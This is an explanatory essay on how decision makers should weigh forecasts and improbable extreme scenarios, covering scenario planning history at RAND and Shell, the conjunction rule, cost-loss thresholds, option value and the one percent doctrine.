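# Possible but improbable: how forecasts and extreme scenarios should inform policy and planning

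## Forecasts, scenarios and what each one claims

Governments and companies have long planned for events they do not expect. Armies write accounts of wars that may never start, bank regulators test lenders against slumps worse than economists predict, and health ministries keep plans for pandemics that may be decades off. Such plans often rest on an extreme scenario, a connected account of one way things could go badly. A scenario can be useful even if nobody thinks it likely. Decision theory, forecasting research, psychology and planning practice all bear on how much it should change a decision.

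Suppose an adviser hands a minister a detailed account of a catastrophe two years away. Each step follows from the one before, and nobody in the department can find an outright mistake. Most forecasters the department consults think the catastrophe is unlikely. The minister could file the document, spend heavily on preparations, buy some cheap protection or wait for further signs. But she first has to work out what the document claims. It may claim that the catastrophe could happen, that this is the most likely way for it to happen, or that it will happen, and those claims would justify very different budgets.

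### Possible, plausible and probable

An event is *possible* if nothing we know rules it out. It is *plausible* if someone judges it credible enough to consider, without putting a number on it. It is *probable* if it is more likely than not. At a June wedding in London, snow is possible, the caterer's van breaking down is plausible, and at least one guest arriving late is probable. "Improbable" covers everything from a 30% chance to one in a billion, which is too wide a range to plan with, so a number is useful wherever someone can supply one.

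"Plausible" is the least clear of the three words. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) describes a method from Oxford whose users decline to give their scenarios probabilities and ask only that they be plausible. It then explains that a plausible scenario is "neither too improbable nor too familiar". Anyone who applies that test has to judge roughly how probable a scenario is, even if they don't state a number. Planners have argued for decades over whether to state one.

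A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely it is: "There is a 70% chance of rain on Saturday afternoon." A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold: "If the guests drink as they did last year, the wine runs out by nine." The person making this projection does not claim that the guests will drink as they did last year, so the calculation can be correct even if the wine lasts until midnight. A *scenario* is a connected account of one way the future could go: "The van breaks down at noon, lunch arrives at four, and by then half the guests have gone home."

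Events can count against a forecast, but they count much less against a scenario. A van that arrives on time doesn't show that it was silly to think about breakdowns. This is fair, but it lets the writer of a scenario claim foresight if the story comes true and say it was never a prediction if it doesn't.

Specialists mostly agree on what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) gathered 77 published definitions and counted the words in them. "Future" appeared 85 times, "possible" 26 times and "plausible" 19 times, while "probable" was not among the 26 most common terms. This partly reflects their sources, which came mainly from a school of planning that prizes plausibility. They also found that scenarios come in sets whose members differ in meaningful ways. By that standard, the minister has only part of a scenario exercise, because there are no alternatives to the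 one story.

Even a full set of scenarios doesn't stop people from reading them as forecasts. Planners at the oil company Shell, who did more than anyone to spread the method in business, wrote sets of six or seven in the early years and cut this to three by the mid-1970s. Managers then tended to take the middle one as a best guess, according to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell insiders. From 1989 the planners usually wrote two.

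### The likeliest year and the median year

Dates cause a confusion of their own, and an invented example shows it best. Suppose that a forecaster estimates when a crop disease will first reach a country, counting from now, and arrives at these chances:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 7% | 37% |
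| 5 | 6% | 43% |
| 6 | 5% | 48% |
| 7 | 4% | 52% |
| 8 to 20 | 28% | 80% |
| Later, or never | 20% | – |

Year 2 is the most likely single year, which makes it the *mode*, or modal year. The *median* is the year in which the running total of probability passes one half, and it falls five years later, in year 7. The median is later than the mode because the yearly probabilities peak early and then decline slowly, so the years after the peak together account for most of the probability even though each has only a small share.

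The forecaster can accurately say "our most likely year is year 2" but not "we expect it by year 2", because there is an 80% chance that the disease will not have arrived by then. The forecaster could name year 2 as the most likely year and also offer five to one against it without contradiction. Scenario writers have a good reason to set a story in the most likely year, since they have to pick one. Readers can then easily mistake the date on the cover for the date by which the writers expect the event, as many did with AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence.

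The mode has another weakness, which is that it depends on how one slices the future. Treat "later, or never" as a single outcome and it becomes the modal one, with 20% against 15% for year 2. The median stays put under that change. (The average date, which might seem the natural compromise, doesn't exist here, because "never" has no date to put into the sum.)

The *tail* of a distribution is its unlikely, extreme end. In the table, the long tail lies in the far future, where it does no harm, so a planner worries more about the early end. A measure's *lead time* is the time it needs to become effective. If breeding a resistant crop takes three years, the decision whether to start now depends most directly on the 30% chance of arrival within three years, which neither the mode nor the median shows.

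### When nobody knows the odds

All of this assumed that the forecaster could give meaningful probabilities. In its narrow sense, *risk* means that people can work out the odds, as a casino can for roulette. *Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know the probabilities or cannot agree on them. Herman Kahn, the American defence analyst who did most to establish scenarios as a method, made much the same distinction in Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*. He contrasted fair dice and horse races with unexplored territory, where an observer may not know how many dice there are, which horses are running or even what counts as winning. Kahn thought that a probability stated in unexplored territory may describe little beyond the beliefs of the person stating it, though he allowed that polling people of good judgement was sometimes the most an analyst could usefully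 do.

*Calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is the usual check on whether such numbers carry any information. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happen. The check needs many forecasts. For example, if the crop disease arrived in year 2, that would prove very little against a forecaster who had given it a 20% chance of arriving by then.

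### Kahn at RAND

Kahn came to scenarios through his work on mathematical calculation and his distrust of it. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces how the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the American military, hired him in 1947 as a mathematical physicist. He became an expert in Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a probability by repeated random trials. For example, one can estimate the chance of winning at solitaire by playing a thousand games and counting the wins. Kahn knew how much such a calculation depended on its assumptions. In a 1957 survey of RAND's techniques, he and Irwin Mann separated "statistical" uncertainty, which mathematics could handle, from "real" uncertainty, which came from differing assumptions and objectives. Their examples of real uncertainty included how much weight different people give to civilian and military lives,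 a difference that more computing power would not settle.

From the late 1950s, RAND's analysts wrote scenarios to add what their calculations left out, mainly believable settings in which someone might use a future weapon. Spaniol and Rowland repeat the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested "scenario", an old film term, because "screenplay" lacked dignity, and that Kahn liked it because it emphasized making up a story more than forecasting. In 1961 Kahn left RAND to found the Hudson Institute with two colleagues. The institute later offered the method to companies, and its clients included Shell.

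Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener made the case for scenarios in 1967, in a text now available as Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*. They argued that a scenario makes an analyst deal with details that abstract argument lets him skip. It can also stand in for case histories where real ones are scarce, and in the 1960s nuclear war was the obvious example. To critics who complained that scenarios could be divorced from reality, they replied that the scenario "is not used as a predictive device". That is a good answer to the objection that a scenario won't come true, but it is little help to a minister who has a budget to set and needs to know how much weight to give the scenario.

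They also warned against considering only plausible or probable cases, because events keep unfolding in ways that observers would have dismissed beforehand. I think we can accept this warning, but little follows from it.

 The surprises of the past are a reason to consider more scenarios, and they do nothing to raise the odds of any particular one.

### Wack at Shell

In 1965 Shell introduced a computer-driven planning system that looked six years ahead and, in effect, assumed that existing trends would continue. That year it also assigned Ted Newland, a company veteran in London, to think about the future. Pierre Wack, a planner from Shell's French company, joined the effort a few years later, and the team finished its first formal round of scenarios in November 1971.

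Wack considered that round of scenarios a failure. In *Scenarios* (1985), he describes four tidy, consistent futures that Shell's top managers could not use, because the scenarios only quantified uncertainties that everyone could already see. His team then studied the motives of the oil-producing countries. None of them had both ample reserves and a use for all the money that pumping at full capacity would bring, so they had good reason to hold oil back, however much demand Western forecasters predicted.

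Shell's scenarios of September 1972 fell into two groups. In one, oil supply was interrupted when a price agreement was renegotiated in 1975. In the other, the world avoided an interruption, and the team used these scenarios to show managers what they would have to believe in order to carry on as before. Those assumptions turned out to be far-fetched, and one version needed three miracles. First, every oil province would have to yield the necessary reserves. Shell's own staff gave each province a 30% chance of this, but only a very small chance that all of them would succeed. Second, the producers would have to run down their reserves to suit their customers. Third, no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity.

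Wack did think that some things could be forecast. Anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. He called such things predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to unfold. By 1973 his team had classed the oil disruption as one. They were sure it was coming, but did not know when, how far prices would rise or how governments would react. To measure what Shell would lose if they were wrong about the timing, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. They then calculated Shell's *regret*, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded.

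Shell's scenarios, the most famous in business, had a forecast at their centre, in the sense defined above. Wack's team did not think them improbable, which weakens the case for citing Shell as a reason to act on an improbable scenario.

Wack judged a scenario by whether it changed how managers saw the world around them. He adopted this test after finding that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the 1972 scenarios, even though the presentations had been well received. He argued that managers make decisions using a mental picture of how their business works, so a study will not affect their decisions unless it changes that picture.

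The oil embargo came in October 1973, and Shell (2013) maintains that its decision makers were mentally prepared because they had already imagined the worst. Wack, more cautiously, credits the 1973 scenarios with addressing managers' deepest concerns, but adds that the events of October convinced any who still doubted. Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios led directly to better strategy or higher profits, and gives business publishers much of the credit for the method's reputation. Wilkinson and Kupers, who admire the practice, report that Shell's top management largely ignored its scenarios in the 1980s and that the scenario operation nearly closed at least three times. Settling whether the scenarios improved Shell's decisions would require comparing its decisions in those years with those of similar oil companies that had no scenario team, rather than relying on the recollections of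 the people who ran Shell's team.

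## Why a convincing story is weak evidence that it will happen

The minister's document was hard to fault because each step followed from the one before. That gives her some reason to believe each link and much less reason to believe the chain. By the *conjunction rule* of probability, two events together can never be more probable than either of them alone. Every wedding at which the van breaks down and lunch comes at four is also a wedding at which the van breaks down. Adding the late lunch can therefore lower the probability of the story or leave it unchanged, but it can't raise it. (Psychologists have found that people often judge the other way, because the extra detail makes the story easier to picture.)

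To get the probability of a whole story, one multiplies the chance of each step, given that all the earlier ones have happened:

P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step *n* | all earlier steps)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the minister's scenario has ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. Few readers would object to any single step, but the chance that all ten happen is only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step were 90% likely, the chance would be about 35%. Each step would need to be about 93% likely for the whole scenario to have a 50% chance.

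| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

This arithmetic is easy to abuse. The probability of each step has to be conditional on what has already happened in the story. Bread riots might have a 2% chance in an ordinary year and a 40% chance after a failed harvest, so using 2% in a story that includes a failed harvest makes the story look far less likely than it is. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. A critic may split an 80% step into two equally likely ones, but each should then get about 89%. A critic who keeps assigning 80% to ever smaller steps can bring the probability of any story close to zero, even if the events actually happened.

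An estimate of a catastrophe's probability should leave out the steps in the scenario that the catastrophe doesn't depend on. If the health secretary resigns halfway through the scenario but the catastrophe would have happened anyway, including the resignation makes the scenario as a whole less likely but doesn't change the probability of the catastrophe.

### Many routes to the same outcome

The opposite error is to dismiss an outcome because one story about it is improbable. The invented forecast for the crop disease gave a 20% chance of arrival within two years. Suppose that figure is the sum of five routes: imported seed, spores blown from a neighbouring country, soil on second-hand machinery, a traveller's smuggled cuttings and infected packing material. Each has a 4% chance of being the route by which the disease *first* arrives. Only one route can be first, so the chances simply add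 up to 20%. (If they were instead five independent 4% chances that could overlap, the total would be about 18.5%.)

Suppose someone now writes a vivid scenario in which the disease arrives on infected seed, which has a 4% chance of happening. If a critic then proves that seed cannot carry the disease, the scenario is ruled out, but the overall chance of arrival falls only to about 16%. And if the scenario survives every criticism, the minister still learns nothing about the other four routes.

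She needs to know the chance of a class of outcomes, such as "the disease arrives within two years and destroys at least a tenth of the harvest". Which outcomes to include depends on what she could do about them. A resistant crop protects against all five routes, so the 20% chance is relevant to whether she should breed one. Seed inspection works against only one route and can lower the chance by at most four percentage points, however frightening the seed story is. The story is useful for working out which measures would help, but not for estimating how likely the outcome is.

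### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show how an outcome would come about and that no known fact rules it out, but showing even this takes more than a good story. In *What's the worst case?*, the philosopher Gregor Betz (2010) argues for distinguishing between types of possibility. A hypothesis is a *verified* possibility if someone has shown that it fits what we know, which means only that the event could happen. It is refuted if someone has shown that it conflicts with what we know. The remaining hypotheses are those that people have conceived but neither verified nor refuted.

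If laboratory tests find live spores on seed after six months in a dry warehouse, and ships bring seed from infected regions in three weeks, then the fungus's arrival by seed is a verified possibility. If freezing kills every spore, arrival in frozen grain is refuted. A mutation that lets the fungus attack a second crop may be merely conceived, meaning neither verified as possible nor refuted. A long scenario usually mixes well-documented steps with merely conceived ones, and one conceived step makes the whole scenario merely conceived, even if every other step is well documented.

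The steps also have to fit together. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) argues that a simulated future counts as possible only if the model's assumptions are, together, consistent with current knowledge. Since most models contain assumptions known to be false, he doubts that climate, energy or economic models can verify much about what is possible. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* offers the good reply that astronomers learn about the solar system from models that treat planets as points. A false assumption does no harm where the result doesn't depend on it. For a written scenario, this means asking which simplifications the ending depends on.

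Betz gives two examples of the mistake of treating what has not been shown to be possible as impossible. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, took its range for future sea levels entirely from model simulations. The range was too narrow because the models left out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. The second example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A safety group argued that it could not produce a black hole that swallows the Earth, because no consistent physical account led to that outcome. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but notes that refuting every story anyone has told about how an outcome could happen does not show that it is impossible, since there may be a story nobody has thought of.

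Betz's categories are valuable because the minister can use them to see which claims people have checked, but she can't use them to see which are likely. A possibility can be verified and still have a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, while one that someone has merely conceived may turn out to be quite probable. In a later paper Betz concluded that policymakers should consider all the types, which is sound but leaves her with a long list of possibilities.

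A long list of scenarios also tempts people to pick one, and Betz observes that if the range is wide enough, picking one can justify any recommendation. In 2015 an auditor told the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion, depending on the scenario. The energy companies had set aside €38.3 billion. The economics minister concluded that the reserves were sufficient, which is true only towards the low end of the range. A minister alarmed by the highest estimate could have used the same report to demand another €39 billion.

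### Does an equally good story support the opposite action?

Some arguments go straight from "this could happen" to "so we must act". Hansson, a philosopher of risk, calls these mere possibility arguments in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005). In the negative form, A can lead to B and B should not happen, so we should not do A. In the positive form, B is something good, so we should do A. Hansson was writing about nanotechnology, where enthusiasts and critics both argued this way and each side noticed the uncertainty mainly in the other's predictions.

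He doesn't reject all such arguments. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head for fun and is about to pull the trigger, "Don't, it might be loaded" is a good argument, even with no reason to think that it is loaded. Someone might similarly want to stop research on tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body, because they might prove toxic after years of use. But the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do. The visitor gives up nothing by putting the pistol down, whereas stopping the research could deprive patients of a cure.

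Mere possibilities are unlimited in number. Almost any action could start a chain of events that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson proposes two tests for deciding which possibilities deserve attention.

In the *test of alternative effects*, people ask whether the same action could also have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. Someone might oppose insect-sized flying robots because armies could attack with them. But armies could also use them to gather intelligence, and if good intelligence makes war less likely, the robots might prevent one. Hansson leaves that dispute open. The test is useful because it makes people state their assumptions, for instance that better weapons lead to more or worse wars.

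The *test of alternative causes* is to check whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. For example, critics said that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Almost any useful new technology could do that, including whatever the money for nanotechnology would otherwise fund, so the argument is no reason to single out nanotechnology.

The minister can apply both tests to her problem. Her adviser says she should ban seed imports at once because infected seed could bring in the disease. But a sudden ban could also bring it in, by leaving farmers short of seed and leading some to buy uninspected seed from smugglers. If neither story is more plausible than the other, the first gives her no reason for a ban. She might still want faster laboratory screening for the disease, which would help in both cases.

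The phrase "not less plausible" is there to stop anyone from using a mere possibility to argue against better information. If the minister knows that smuggling has followed every previous ban, she is comparing likelihoods, and mere possibility no longer settles the question. Hansson accepts this. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, likewise calls these arguments weak and preliminary, and expects fuller analysis to replace them. The test can also be overused, because a clever opponent can always invent an opposite story. If any invention counted, the test would defeat every warning, so the rival story should have to meet the same standard of evidence for its mechanism.

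Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, built the tests into a longer procedure. Analysts look for possibilities that point in different directions, have scientists refute or refine them, apply the two tests, and then judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. A possibility is more serious if it is novel, if its effects have no limits in space or time, or if it interferes with complex systems. Finally, analysts look for a course of action they could defend in hindsight. None of these steps requires a number, though judging seriousness comes close to requiring one.

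### Whether to give scenarios a probability

Shell's planners judged their scenarios by plausibility alone. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist of the "essential unity" between his ideas and the company's scenarios, a connection Derbyshire sets out in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*. Shackle thought that probability worked for repeatable trials but failed for what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. For example, a government that develops a new weapon provokes its enemies to respond, and can never face the original choice again.

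Shackle proposed a scale of *potential surprise* instead of probability. A planner asks how surprised she would be, given her current view of the world, if an outcome occurred. The scale runs from zero, for outcomes that seem perfectly possible, to astonishment, for those that seem impossible. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a planner who thinks of a sixth route for the crop disease can add it without changing her ratings of the other five. If she were using probabilities, which must add up to 100%, she would have to lower at least one of the others.

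That is convenient for someone who doubts that her list is complete. But a forecaster can get much of the same benefit by reserving some probability for "something else", and the surprise scale loses information needed for budgeting. In the usual formal treatment of such scales, a story is as surprising as its most surprising step, and an outcome is as surprising as its least surprising route. A story with ten mildly surprising steps is therefore only mildly surprising, although the chance of all ten happening may be 11%. Similarly, an outcome with five equally surprising routes is no less surprising than an outcome with one. The scale can help planners collect possibilities, but the minister can't use it to work out their combined probability.

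In 2001, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider publicly objected to the IPCC publishing scenarios of future emissions without probabilities. Betz cites Schneider's article as a prominent defence of the view that probability is the right way to express every kind of uncertainty. There is also a practical case for including probabilities, since a policymaker who receives scenarios without them has to guess, and she usually knows less than the people who wrote the scenarios. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that there were good scientific reasons why nobody could determine the likelihood of events so far ahead. Population, technology and politics in the 2080s depend on choices that people have yet to make.

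Their point is a strong argument against giving a precise figure for 2100, but a much weaker one against giving a wide range or saying that one scenario looks a good deal less likely than another. It is also a weak argument against giving odds for a catastrophe two years away. Withholding odds also did not stop readers from supplying their own, as the later history of high-emission scenarios shows.

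Counting scenarios, however, is a bad way to produce the numbers. If 100 out of 162 published energy scenarios contain a boom in solar power, the chance of a boom isn't therefore 62%, because the modellers did not draw their scenarios at random from all possible futures. Betz criticises a 2011 study of 162 such scenarios for an inference of this kind. He is almost as critical of asking experts for probabilities when nobody has shown that they can judge the matter in question, and he cites a study of ocean currents in which the experts' probabilities broke the rules of probability. He is right to demand evidence of skill, but his objection doesn't show that such evidence is unobtainable. A minister who ignores the experts' numbers will still act on somebody's hunch, quite possibly her own, about how likely the outcome is.

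Granger Morgan and David Keith argued in 2008 that detailed storylines without probabilities make people overconfident. Each added detail makes the story seem more likely and makes other routes to the same outcome harder to imagine. If they are right, readers still judge likelihood when probabilities are left out, but they judge it less accurately.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word "plausible" leads people to consider a wider range of outcomes, as planners hope. They showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces behind deaths from COVID-19 in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, and the current figures. The participants then gave a high and a low value for some months ahead. One group had to give "probable" values, another "plausible" ones and a third "surprising" ones.

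For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £85,000 in the "probable" group, depending on how complicated the diagram was. It was £83,000 to £100,000 in the "plausible" group and £174,000 to £213,000 in the "surprising" group. The difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for COVID-19 deaths. Asking for surprising values widened the range for both.

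This weakens the claim that planners avoid the limits of probability by asking for plausible futures. However, the participants were online volunteers, not experts in either subject, and a few enormous guesses raised the COVID-19 averages. More importantly, the experiment measured how wide the ranges were, and a wider range is not always better. Planners can ask for "surprising" futures to find extreme cases, but they then have an even greater need for someone to estimate how likely those cases are.

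In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramírez and Selin (2014) reject the choice between plausibility and probability and tentatively suggest that planners combine them. In a combination that fits the arithmetic of the crop disease well, planners could write the stories without numbers and ask forecasters for the probability of the outcome class, with a note on how much evidence supports it. A 4% estimate based on inspections of ten thousand seed shipments deserves more trust than a 4% estimate that someone offered in a meeting.

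### Pricing an invented catastrophe

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more formal combination for catastrophes involving advanced AI. It starts from a request that the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program sent to insurers. The request describes a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the southwest. No such attack had happened. The insurers had to estimate what they would lose on property, business interruption and workers' medical costs.

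Under the proposal, an agency would write a similarly detailed story about an AI catastrophe and give it to a separate community of underwriters, who price risks for insurers. The underwriters would estimate the probability of the event and the losses if it occurred, and update their estimates in light of real events. The agency would combine the results, publish them with the story and start again with a new one. Over many rounds, this would produce estimates for catastrophes that nobody had previously imagined. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, which seems wise because people who have spent months on a story are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

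To estimate the losses from a bomb, an insurer needs to know the street corner and the wind direction, because they determine which buildings become unusable. But each of those details makes the story less probable, and the chance of that bomb exploding on that corner at that hour is practically zero. Calculating a total probability by adding up such stories would take an impossible number of them, and they would have to be mutually exclusive for the sum to be valid.

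Carpenter and colleagues ask how much narrative is needed to infer severity and frequency. They contrast their detailed stories with prediction markets, where people bet on vaguer questions, such as whether terrorists will attack Paris before a given date. Vaguer questions are better for estimating frequency. Underwriters could use the Atlanta story to estimate the damage, then estimate the probability of a radioactive bomb in any large American city within ten years.

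## When a small probability is enough to justify action

Suppose forecasters put the chance of the minister's catastrophe at 5%. The catastrophe would cost the country £200 billion, and a £2 billion programme would halve the damage. If she does nothing, the expected loss is 5% of £200 billion, or £10 billion. The programme cuts this to £5 billion, and adding its own cost brings the total to £7 billion. It therefore saves the country £3 billion on average, even though the country will probably never need it.

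By this reckoning, a measure is worth buying when

p × L × e > C

where *p* is the probability of the event, *L* is the loss it would cause, *e* is the share of that loss the measure prevents and *C* is the cost of the measure. Dividing both sides by L × e gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays:

p > C / (L × e)

For the minister's programme this is 2 / (200 × 0.5), or 2%.

At a probability of exactly 2%, the programme breaks even. Fifty such programmes, each against an unrelated catastrophe with a 2% chance, would cost £100 billion in total. On average one catastrophe would happen, and the programme against it would save £100 billion. The other 49 programmes would look like waste, so a minister who follows the rule correctly should expect a lot of criticism.

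Meteorologists often use this *cost-loss* reasoning to work out what a forecast is worth (Roulston and Smith, 2004). A fruit grower who can save a £10,000 crop by spending £500 on heaters should light them whenever the chance of frost is above 5%, so she doesn't need to know whether it is 20% or 40%. Similarly, if the minister's threshold for acting is 2%, she should act whether her forecasters say 5% or 15%. But if one says 1% and another says 4%, the decision depends on who is right, and the minister has a reason to pay for better evidence.

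The formula also shows that the size of a catastrophe is not enough to justify a measure. A programme that would prevent none of a £10 trillion loss is worth nothing, however probable the loss is. A minister learns little about *e* from a scenario with fifty pages on the disaster and one on the remedy, yet *e* may be the hardest of the four numbers to estimate.

Losing a pound in a ruined economy does more harm than paying a pound of tax in a prosperous one, and simply adding up pounds leaves out that difference. If the minister thinks it does twice as much harm, she can count the avoidable loss as £200 billion instead of £100 billion, and the threshold falls to 1%.

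### What the measure does if the event never comes

So far the programme has had no effect unless the catastrophe happens. Few real measures are like that. Extra hospital wards are useful in an ordinary winter, while slaughtering healthy cattle to stop an epidemic ruins farmers whether or not the epidemic was coming. If a measure brings a benefit *B* when the event doesn't happen, the threshold becomes

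p > (C − B) / (L × e − B)

Harm counts as a negative benefit. The effect on the minister's £2 billion programme is large:

| Effect if the catastrophe never comes | Lowest probability at which the programme pays |
|---|---|
| £2 billion of benefit | Any |
| £1 billion of benefit | 1.0% |
| None | 2.0% |
| £3 billion of harm | 4.9% |
| £10 billion of harm | 10.9% |

People who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is can still agree on a measure whose benefits in ordinary years cover its cost. The catastrophe must be much more likely to justify a harmful measure than a harmless one, even if both are proposed in response to the same scenario.

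False alarms can also do harm. Roulston and Smith modelled people who follow warnings less often after more false alarms, and found that it can be better to set the probability for issuing a warning higher than the simple cost-loss threshold. If a government evacuates a city every time there is a 2% risk of disaster, about 49 out of 50 evacuations will be false alarms, and after a few of them many residents will stay at home.

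### Lead times and the price of waiting

The invented forecast for the crop disease gave a 30% chance of arrival within three years and an 80% chance within twenty. The resistant crop has a three-year lead time and helps only if it is ready before the disease arrives. If the minister starts now, there is a 30% chance that the crop comes too late and a 50% chance that it comes in time to be useful. If she waits two years for better evidence, the crop is ready after year 5 and the chance that it is useful falls to 37%, because there is a 13% chance that the disease arrives in year 4 or 5.

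Waiting for proof may mean waiting until a field is infected. A warning sign can prompt a measure in time only if it appears before the event by at least the measure's lead time. A sign that comes six months ahead is early enough for a measure that takes three months, but not for one that takes three years.

The timing of a risk can matter as much as its size. Suppose the minister can choose between two measures. The slow one costs £2 billion, takes three years to become effective and then prevents £100 billion of damage. The quick one costs £0.5 billion, works at once for three years and prevents £20 billion. Two forecasters both put the total chance of the catastrophe at 10%, but one expects it soon and the other expects it later. Ignoring interest, the average net gains are:

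| | Short timeline: 9% within three years, 1% later | Long timeline: 1% within three years, 9% later |
|---|---|---|
| Slow measure | −£1.0 billion | +£7.0 billion |
| Quick measure | +£1.3 billion | −£0.3 billion |

Someone who believes the short timeline should choose the quick measure over the slow one, even though the slow one prevents five times as much damage. People can easily get this wrong because a frightening scenario set two years from now makes them want the most powerful measure available, which may well take five years.

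A short timeline also favours measures that are easy to reverse, because the minister will soon see whether the forecast catastrophe happens. If three years pass without one, the first forecaster's remaining probability is only about 1%. The minister can then let a stockpiling contract lapse, but she can't recover money spent on a half-finished tunnel.

Economists call the advantage of not committing too early *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still develop it later, but it can't undo flooding the valley if the land turns out to be precious. Quasi-option value exists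 only if there is uncertainty, the commitment is irreversible and the decision maker will learn something by waiting.

For example, suppose there is a 15% chance that a fungus will attack the country's orchards and do £100 billion of damage. Felling the orchards would prevent this, at a cost of £10 billion. Felling now prevents an average of £15 billion of damage, for a net gain of £5 billion, so it is justified under the basic rule. Now suppose a laboratory can establish within a year whether the fungus is coming. If the minister waits, she has to fell only in the 15% of cases where it is. The average net gain rises to 15% of £90 billion, or £13.5 billion, so keeping the option open is worth an extra £8.5 billion.

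This assumes that the fungus doesn't arrive during the year of testing. If a fungus that is coming has a one-in-five chance of arriving before the test is finished, waiting is worth £10.8 billion and is still the better choice. If the chance is four in five, waiting is worth only £2.7 billion, and she should fell the orchards now. Acting now can therefore be better than waiting when the threat may arrive soon, even if the action is drastic and the test is good.

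Catastrophes are often irreversible too, so the argument doesn't always favour delay. The OECD notes that both the benefits at stake and the costs of a policy can be irreversible, and gives fishing fleets as an example of equipment with no other use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the idea with a similar one in business, where a company may gain by postponing a factory it would like to build. In both cases the best first step may be to invest in the ability to act later. If planting a small field of resistant seed now would cut the time needed for a national switch from three years to one, the minister could plant it and have two more years to learn whether she needs the switch.

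### The one percent doctrine

The best-known rule for acting on a small probability comes from the journalist Ron Suskind's account of a White House meeting in November 2001. He read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, an interview about his book of the same name. The CIA had told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. By Suskind's account, Cheney replied that even a 1% chance of such scientists helping al-Qaeda get a bomb called for the same response as "a certainty". He added that the issue was not analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence.

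Acting on a 1% chance can be sensible. If a nuclear explosion in a city would cost a trillion dollars, and a plan would prevent it entirely, a 1% chance justifies spending up to $10 billion on the plan. That would pay for extensive intelligence work and many locks for nuclear stores. Cheney was also speaking two months after the September 11 attacks, which few people had expected, when officials feared another attack.

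By treating a 1% chance as a certainty, the doctrine justifies a hundred times as much spending as the calculation does, $1 trillion instead of $10 billion. It also makes no distinction between a 1% threat and a 60% threat, so it can't help anyone choose between them. In *One Percent Madness*, a hostile commentary, Parry (2006) objected that such a low threshold makes it impossible to weigh dangers against one another.

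Treating a small chance as a certainty is most dangerous when the response is itself destructive. Cheney later applied this reasoning to Saddam Hussein's Iraq, according to Suskind's account as related by the Carnegie Endowment (2006). Suppose a military action costs $300 billion, does $200 billion of harm if the threat was not real, and prevents a $1 trillion loss if it was. By the formula above, the probability needed to justify the action is (300 + 200) / (1,000 + 200), or about 42%, far above 1%.

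In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind complained that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard. Acting on suspicion alone forgoes the value of analysis, which can be the best thing to buy when a threat is improbable and the response is expensive. With the same invented figures, the military action isn't worth taking at a 1% probability. But an investigation that established for certain whether the threat was real, in time to act on the answer, would save an average of 1% of $700 billion, so it would be worth up to $7 billion.

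### Planning on the worst case

The calculation needs a probability, and sometimes no reliable estimate is available. One alternative is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule is so cautious that someone who always followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize, because they might be hit by a car.

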